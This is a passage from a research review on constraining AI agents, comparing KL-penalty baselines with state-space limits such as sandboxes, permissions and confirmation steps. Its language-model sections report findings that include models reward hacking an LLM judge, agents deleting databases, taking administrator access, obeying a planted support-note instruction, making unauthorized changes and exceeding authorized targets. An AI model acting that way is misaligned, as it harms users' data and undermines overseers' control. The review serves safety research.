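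| Situation | Behavior limit | State limit | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original factory | Output 115, pollution 15 | Output 110, pollution 10 | Whether someone listed pollution |
| Dirtier fuel | Output 115, pollution 45 | Output 103, pollution 9 | Whether the environment is stable |
| Harmless filter | Output 115, filter on at most 5% of days | Output 200, filter on any day | Whether the baseline includes the best options |
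| Filter with unmeasured fumes | Output 115, fumes up to 5 | Output 200, fumes up to 100 | Whether the list of variables is complete |
| Baseline dirty on 90% of days | Output 195, pollution 95 | Output 110, pollution 10 | Whether the baseline is good |

### The policy inside a reference state

The state limit did well with dirtier fuel and with a dirty baseline because the designer had fixed it at 10 in advance. If the designer had instead set it by simulating the baseline policy and measuring the river afterwards, it would have been 30 with the dirtier fuel and 90 with the dirty baseline. The state limit would then have depended on the baseline and on a stable environment, just as the behavior limit does, although it would still have allowed the filter every day.

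Many proposed state-space limits compute their reference state this way. In the general formula of Lindner and colleagues, the reference is the state that results from following a "default" or "safe" policy, usually one of doing nothing. Of the three common reference states, only the starting state requires no policy, but it has the serious drawback of counting changes the agent didn't cause. If a neighboring plant releases 4 units into the same river, a limit measured from the starting state leaves the factory only 6 dirty days, or gives the agent a reason to shut the neighbor down, which researchers call interference. To subtract the neighbor's share, the agent has to predict the river's state if the factory had acted differently, and that prediction requires a policy for the factory.

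Krakovna and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for staying able to complete future tasks, and tested it with and without a default policy. In the sushi gridworld, where neural networks estimated the reward, agents interfered with the dish an average of 0.64 times per episode without a default policy and 0.05 times with one. In four other gridworlds, which tested for side effects such as broken vases, the two versions scored the same. Nothing in those worlds changes unless the agent acts, so the default policy had nothing to filter out.

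A poor default policy causes the same problem as a poor baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. If doing nothing is the default, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest following the road as the default instead, but say such defaults are hard to define without referring to a particular task.

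Researchers disagree about what the default policy is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy that harms neither the environment nor the agent. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent whatever would happen anyway, good or bad, so that the agent isn't responsible for events it didn't cause. Under the second view, the factory's default could be an idle plant, which releases nothing. A limit of 10 units above that default doesn't inherit the old routine's faults. This works only where stopping is harmless, so it wouldn't work for the car.

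The stepwise reference state is the state that would have resulted if the agent had followed its own policy up to the latest step and then skipped only the latest action. The reference therefore moves with the agent, as the center of a trust region does. Suppose the factory could release at most 1 unit more each day than if it had run clean that day. It could run dirty every day and release 100 units in total without breaking the limit. A penalty avoids this particular problem because every dirty day adds to the total penalty.

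A stepwise penalty still gives the agent no reason to prevent a delayed harm it has set in motion, as with the open front door. Comparing the world to one in which the agent never acted does give it a reason, but can also lead it to undo the useful results of its task, which researchers call offsetting. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), suggests preventing offsetting through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every moment the task stays done. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise version.

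To capture delayed effects, a method may need another assumption about the agent's policy. Many methods predict what an action will lead to by simulating the agent doing nothing afterwards. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump can't plan its landing in such a simulation. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

In the discussion under Krakovna's post, Alex Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy to represent normal behavior and using it as the baseline instead of doing nothing. Turner noted that attainable utility preservation could then be seen as improving on that policy. This is close to safe policy improvement, with a trained policy as the baseline.

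### What still separates them

Even when both limits use the same baseline policy, only the state limit compares outcomes, so applying it requires predicting what the world would have been like under the baseline. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that doing nothing is well defined in toy environments but not in the real world, and that chance events make the comparison even harder.

Suppose the neighboring plant has a 10% chance of spilling 40 units. The reference averages over chance, so it includes 4 units from the neighbor, although the true amount is always 0 or 40. If there is no spill, the factory can release 4 extra units without breaking its limit. If there is a spill, the river is 36 units above the reference before the factory has done anything. In a simulation, Krakovna and colleagues can rerun the same random events under the default policy, but this isn't possible with a real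 river. A behavior limit avoids the problem because it compares only the probabilities of actions.

State limits also depend on which direction of change counts. If the reference is 90 units of pollution and the limit allows a change of 5 units in either direction, the factory has to release at least 85. A limit on increases alone would fix this, but setting it requires knowing that less pollution is better. Krakovna said in the same interview that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about human preferences. In an example she attributes to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special to someone.

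A behavior limit includes such information indirectly, because people judged the baseline acceptable. If the baseline always carries the bucket around the pool, a behavior limit discourages knocking the bucket into the pool, even if nobody has explained why the water matters.

### Using both limits at once

An agent could have both limits. In the factory, it would stay within 0.05 of the baseline's choices each day and keep its expected pollution at or below 10. The pollution limit has to apply to the expected amount because, under the behavior limit, each day is dirty with probability at least 0.05, and even at that minimum about 1% of runs would release more than 10 units.

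In the original factory, the combined agent can only match the baseline of 110 units of output and 10 of pollution. The combination is more useful when the filter is available. The agent can then increase output only by using the filter, because extra dirty days would break the pollution limit. It makes 115 units, releases 10 units of pollution, and causes at most 5 units of unmeasured fumes. The pollution limit controls the harm people know about, and the behavior limit restricts how much the agent uses a method they haven't tried. If the filter is harmless, the agent makes 85 fewer units than it could have.

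The limits can also contradict each other. With the dirtier fuel, the pollution limit requires a dirty-day probability of at most 0.033, but the behavior limit requires at least 0.05. With the dirty baseline, they require at most 0.1 and at least 0.85, respectively. No policy satisfies both limits in either case, so one has to be relaxed.

Satija and colleagues avoid the conflict by requiring the new policy to do no worse than the baseline on each named reward. The baseline always meets this requirement and is at zero distance from itself, so a solution always exists. But if a factory's baseline releases 90 units of pollution, its limit would be 90. They also describe a version with limits chosen in advance, which returns no solution if the data can't support a guarantee.

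Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, loosen the behavior limit instead. Their method is for baselines that may themselves break the cost limit. Each update has three steps:

1. Improve the reward within a trust region around the current policy.
2. Move the result to the nearest policy within a set distance of the baseline.
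3. Move that result to the nearest policy that meets the cost limit.

The distance in the second step starts small and grows whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the last update, until some policy can meet both limits. For the factory, it would have to grow from 0.05 to 0.067 with the dirtier fuel, and to 0.8 with the dirty baseline. A distance of 0.8 would also let the agent use an untested filter on 80% of days, so the behavior limit would no longer give much protection.

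Yang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robot tasks, two traffic tasks and a car-racing game. In the racing game, the agent earned reward for covering the track but could brake at most five times, and its baseline came from a human player's recorded driving. The method was the only one that met the cost limit in every task. On average, it earned 40% more reward than competing methods, with a tenth as many violations. The competing methods that kept a fixed weight on staying close to the baseline had more violations and failed to improve the reward. Yang and colleagues think this is because those methods kept following baselines that were neither safe nor good at the task.

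Their own method earned less reward when they held the distance fixed. In one robot task, letting the distance grow gave 2.3 times as much. In the racing game, the agent first moved toward the human player's driving and later moved away from it. The baseline therefore served mainly as a guide for learning. These experiments are good evidence that a baseline can help an agent meet a specified cost limit. But the agent does best when it moves away from the baseline, which weakens any protection for things nobody specified.

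Satija and colleagues also ran their method on the hospital data without the limit on distance from the doctors' policy, which allows a more direct comparison. According to the estimated model, both versions had to do no worse than the doctors on survival and on the penalty for rare treatments. The table gives the survival score (higher is better) and then the penalty (lower is better). The doctors scored 64.8 on survival and 13.6 on the penalty.

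| What the user gave weight to | Named requirements only | Named requirements and closeness to the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 91.6 and 15.2 | 66.1 and 13.4 |
| Survival and common treatments | 86.8 and 2.5 | 86.8 and 2.5 |
| Common treatments only | 76.1 and 0.07 | 76.1 and 0.07 |
| Neither | 60.3 and 18.4 | 67.7 and 13.2 |

When the user gave weight to common treatments, the closeness limit made almost no difference. When the user gave weight to neither reward, it prevented a policy that was worse than the doctors on both. When the user gave weight only to survival, it kept the penalty within bounds but lowered the survival score by about 25 points. That large loss may have brought very little benefit, since a second estimation method put the penalty without the closeness limit at 13.56, just within the doctors' 13.58.

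A complete ban on unusual treatments did much worse. In a separate test, Satija and colleagues removed from the training data every treatment that doctors had given fewer than 100 times in similar cases. An ordinary algorithm then scored 11.3 on survival, while the doctors scored 66.0. Keeping those treatments in the data and penalizing them scored 86.8. Some of the removed treatments were apparently important, as the filter could be for the factory.

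Other methods also combine the two kinds of limit. Galesloot and colleagues, for example, added a shield to SPIBB. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains language models with a KL penalty toward a reference model and a separate penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds a threshold.

These experiments measure success on specified costs or rewards, so they can't show whether the combination protects omitted values. The closest evidence is the fall in vasopressor recommendations in Satija and colleagues' study. But the penalty for rare treatments probably caused the largest fall, which came when the user weighted both rewards equally, because the closeness limit made no difference to the scores in that setting.

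## How are the two kinds of limit used on language-model agents?

Developers apply behavior-space limits to language models mainly during training, using a KL penalty to discourage the model from behaving very differently from an earlier version of itself. They apply state-space limits mainly after deployment, using sandboxes and permissions to control which files, accounts and networks the model can reach.

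### The KL penalty in training from human feedback

With a KL penalty, RLHF maximizes

J(π, R̃) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, which serves as the baseline policy, and β is the weight of the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the purpose of the penalty. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of the starting model's answers, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers, and the penalty keeps the new model close to them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, needs no separate reward model, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows that it derives from the same objective.

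The penalty was therefore meant to keep the reward accurate, and any protection it gives to values the reward omits is a by-product. Developers who can get an accurate reward another way have less reason to keep the penalty.

### Why some developers dropped it

Several training recipes from 2025 have no KL penalty and use checkable rewards, where a program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models on mathematics problems, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. It removes the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from the starting model, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also avoids learned reward models because they can lead to reward hacking. A model trained with the full recipe scored 50% on a mathematics competition, compared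 with 30% for a standard method, but the published breakdown of that gain covers five other changes, not the removal of the penalty.

*UloRL* (2025), a training recipe for very long answers, takes the same approach. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, which slows training and may not improve results, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes REINFORCE++, a recipe that still subtracts a KL penalty for each token.

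DAPO still limits each update. Training stops pushing a token's probability up once it is 28% higher than in the model that wrote the latest batch of answers, and stops pushing it down once it is 20% lower. But each batch comes from a newer model, so the limit moves as training proceeds, as in a trust region. A token with probability 0.01 could reach 0.85 after 18 batches without exceeding the limit. With the more common upper limit of 20%, it could reach only 0.27. DAPO raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can become common more quickly.

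Checking answers by rule makes the reward a more accurate measure of the answers, but not of anything else the agent does. That may be enough for a mathematics problem, where little besides the answer matters. But a coding agent can pass every test while deleting a file that no test reads. If deleting such files makes the tests easier to pass, nothing in training without a KL penalty discourages the agent from doing it.

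### Gradient regularization as a rival

Ackermann and colleagues propose a replacement for the penalty. They start from the idea that nearly identical answers should have nearly identical true rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two such answers can differ by at most 0.1, but their proxy rewards differ by 2. At least 1.9 of that gap must be error. Sharp peaks in the proxy reward are therefore likely to be mistakes, and the method steers training toward flatter regions by maximizing

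J(π, R̃) − c · ‖∇J(π, R̃)‖²

where ∇J is the gradient, which measures how quickly the proxy return changes as the model's parameters change, and c is a weight. The algorithm computes the gradient at the current parameters and again a small step away, and uses the difference to estimate how to reduce the extra term. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

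Their proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, so only experiments support using the method on language models. In one, they trained small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule or from a second language model, which judged each answer with access to the correct one. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models actually solved.

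| Training method | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's, which supports some developers' decision to drop it. With the judge, the larger model learned to earn high scores for wrong answers when trained without regularization. The KL penalty largely prevented this, and gradient regularization worked better. Gradient regularization also did best in a test of general instruction-following, where a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8%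 with the KL penalty and 44.2% with no regularization.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced with the current model. On a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. They show that, with a penalty weight of β, the best policy after i resets is the same as with a fixed reference and a weight of β/i. Ten resets at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much change as a fixed reference at β = 0.01. But in practice, lowering β did not match the results of resetting, and they attribute this difference to resets leading the model to flatter regions.

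Gradient regularization does not limit how far the model can move from a baseline, and it can't detect a value that the proxy reward omits. If breaking a vase doesn't change the proxy reward, the proxy is flat in that respect, so the method doesn't discourage breaking it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favor regions where the proxy is flat but wrong, although they did not observe this.

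### Does earlier training survive later training?

Even without a fixed anchor, a model might keep habits it learned earlier. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, when a user asks the agent to free up as much disk space as possible, the agent has to infer that it shouldn't delete important files.

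Plaut used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All of them scored poorly on safety at first, because they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut trained them with DPO for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the first round's effect remained:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

Here S_both is the safety score after both rounds, and S_help and S_safe are the scores after training only for helpfulness or only for safety. If S_both were 2.34, S_help 1.5 and S_safe 2.5, persistence would be 0.84, which is the average Plaut found for both values of β tested, 0.05 and 0.1. When the rounds were reversed, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived.

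Plaut argues that a KL-type limit doesn't explain the result. The second round penalized departures from the model that the first round had produced, but the first round had an equally strong penalty for departing from its own starting model and still changed behavior much more. Another possible explanation, which Plaut considers unlikely but hasn't ruled out, is that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

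The result is encouraging because earlier studies of chat models had found that further training, even on harmless data, could erode safety. But across the training configurations, gains in safety were correlated with losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and no trained model became both safe and helpful. The safety scores come from an evaluator model that was given a list of the risks in each task. They show that caution about those risks persisted on average, but they don't establish a limit on harm or cover risks missing from the list.

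### Permissions and sandboxes

State-space limits on agents mostly come from ordinary computer security. A sandbox runs programs without access to the rest of the computer or, often, the internet. File and account permissions determine which data an agent can read or change, and read-only access lets it read data but not change them. A confirmation step holds an action until a person approves it.

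Permissions let a designer list what the agent may change and block everything else, whereas the state-space limits described earlier protect only the variables on a list. An agent that can write to only one folder can't alter the photographs in another, even if nobody thought of the photographs. The operating system enforces this limit, so it holds however training has changed the model. It protects values that nobody listed, as long as they depend only on data outside the folder, the software has no exploitable flaws, and no other program spreads the effects of what the agent writes. The agent can still do anything inside the folder. Read-only access to customer records also doesn't stop an agent that can send email from disclosing them.

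OpenAI lists isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and sandboxed execution among its controls on the development of its GPT-6 Astra model. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, similarly recommends isolating agents and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

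How much permissions help depends on how finely they divide what an agent can do. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, along with its automated backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from an internal copy. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes this and two similar incidents, and notes that in each case the agent's instructions didn't stop it, and a layer the agent couldn't access saved the data.

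They then ran 9,468 trials in which six small open models worked on nine database systems. Some trials used the default access, and others used minimal permissions, mostly taken from the vendors' guidance. On most systems, the minimal permissions stopped the agent from deleting whole tables but let it delete individual records, which ordinary applications often need to do. The permissions prevented all loss of original records on two systems, Valkey and Kafka. On four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, they made almost no difference to that loss and mainly protected a backup copy. Much of the remaining loss on those four came from agents that obeyed an instruction the researchers had planted in a customer-support note.

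A permission also protects data only while the agent lacks broader access. In 24 of 4,032 trials with minimal permissions, an agent obtained and used an administrator's access. Backups set a different kind of limit, allowing temporary changes but preventing permanent ones. In scripted tests without a model, the vendors' minimum backup setup undid every loss of protected records on four relational databases. But someone still has to notice the damage, and in at least a fifth of the damaging trials the agents gave no usable report of what they had done. Most of these agents ran out of turns before they could write one.

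### What agents change without being asked

Larger models also make harmful changes that their permissions allow. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 150 coding tasks. Each task has one hidden test for the requested result and another for a particular harm. In one task, the user wants a script that appends the second of two files to the first and works cleanly when run more than once. An agent met the second requirement by emptying the second file, so there was nothing left to append again.

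| Model | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

Chen and colleagues rewrote ordinary tasks until a weaker model completed the task and caused harm, then kept the best examples, so these rates don't estimate how often the models do harm in everyday use. Human reviewers judged 21 of 25 sampled tasks valid, so some of the counted harms may be debatable. Still, the results show that stronger models often repeat weaker models' mistakes. In the example task, it is reasonable to let the agent write to both files, but that permission also lets it empty either one.

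The software around the model also affects how often an agent goes beyond a request. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding products on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also contained the only copy of some passwords. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask whether to continue, went beyond the request in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three products did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

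Stating the permitted scope in the prompt also helped. On one set of paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had agreed to, but overstepped 17.1% of the time when Qu and colleagues removed that statement. This is evidence for naming limits in the prompt, but someone has to know those limits in advance.

In the email, calendar and ticket tasks of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the user's goal about equally often, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. All the models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, yet they made changes before asking in 38.8% of such tasks. Each task comes with an exact list of authorized changes, which a permission system could in principle enforce.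 But the researchers had to write those lists in advance, and a user who asks an assistant to answer an email is unlikely to write one.

### Confirmation before irreversible actions

Labeling tools by their effects requires less work than listing the authorized changes for every task. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels:

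- A pure tool only computes something from its inputs.
- A read tool looks at data without changing them.
- A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later.
- A destructive tool does something irreversible, such as deleting data, contacting people or spending money.

An agent has to get the user's confirmation before every destructive call. Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone once the recipient has read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. A program replays the agent's actions to check that it got confirmation each time, and also fails any run that changed something outside the goal.

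Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks and changed unrelated items in 10% of the tasks. After training on correct examples, it made no unconfirmed destructive calls, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

The habit did not carry over well to new tools. In 547 tasks in a simulated online shop, the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls. The first two trained versions completed more tasks but made 37 and 24 such calls. Adding the effect labels to the tools' descriptions and varying the tools' names in training reduced the count only from 24 to 19. Another version, trained to decline requests that its tools couldn't serve, made 64.

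Learning to ask is therefore a change in behavior, not a hard limit. Software that holds every destructive call until the user approves it would work as well with unfamiliar tools as with familiar ones, provided the tools are labeled correctly. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has labels for read-only and destructive tools, but Kovalenko and Redchych point out that it treats them as advisory. A tool labeled read-only might still change something. The user must also understand what they are approving, so confirmation offers little protection against a consequence that isn't clear from the label or the request.

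### An agent that went beyond its target

OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, documents agents going beyond the systems they had permission to target. After an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

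This case mainly concerns state-space limits. The authorized target defines which part of the world the agent may affect, but if only the instructions set this boundary, it holds only if the model follows them. Isolation and network restrictions can enforce the boundary from outside the model. Astra's result is a large improvement in behavior, but a score of zero on a test does not guarantee that a model will always stay within the boundary. If a test had 100 independent cases, a model that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

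### Harms outside both the reward and the permissions

Current practice sets no explicit limit on harms that the reward doesn't penalize and permissions don't prevent. For example, if an agent is allowed to edit a folder, permissions don't limit what it does to the files there, and a reward based on tests covers only what the tests check.

A KL budget for whole runs could provide such a bound, at least relative to the baseline model's behavior. But RLHF usually sets a penalty weight instead of a budget, and recipes like *DAPO* have neither. Small per-token divergences also add up. DAPO allows answers of up to 20,480 tokens, and an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token would total about 20 nats at that length. That is enough to make an event certain even if its baseline probability was one in 800 million. Keeping the total to 0.1 nats would require an average of about 0.000005 nats per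 token, which would leave the model very little room to learn.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, as the primary way to prevent misaligned behavior, with monitoring as an additional layer. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorized transactions. These results compare Astra with an earlier model on kinds of harm that OpenAI thought to look for, so they don't set a limit on the harm Astra could do in ways nobody checked for.
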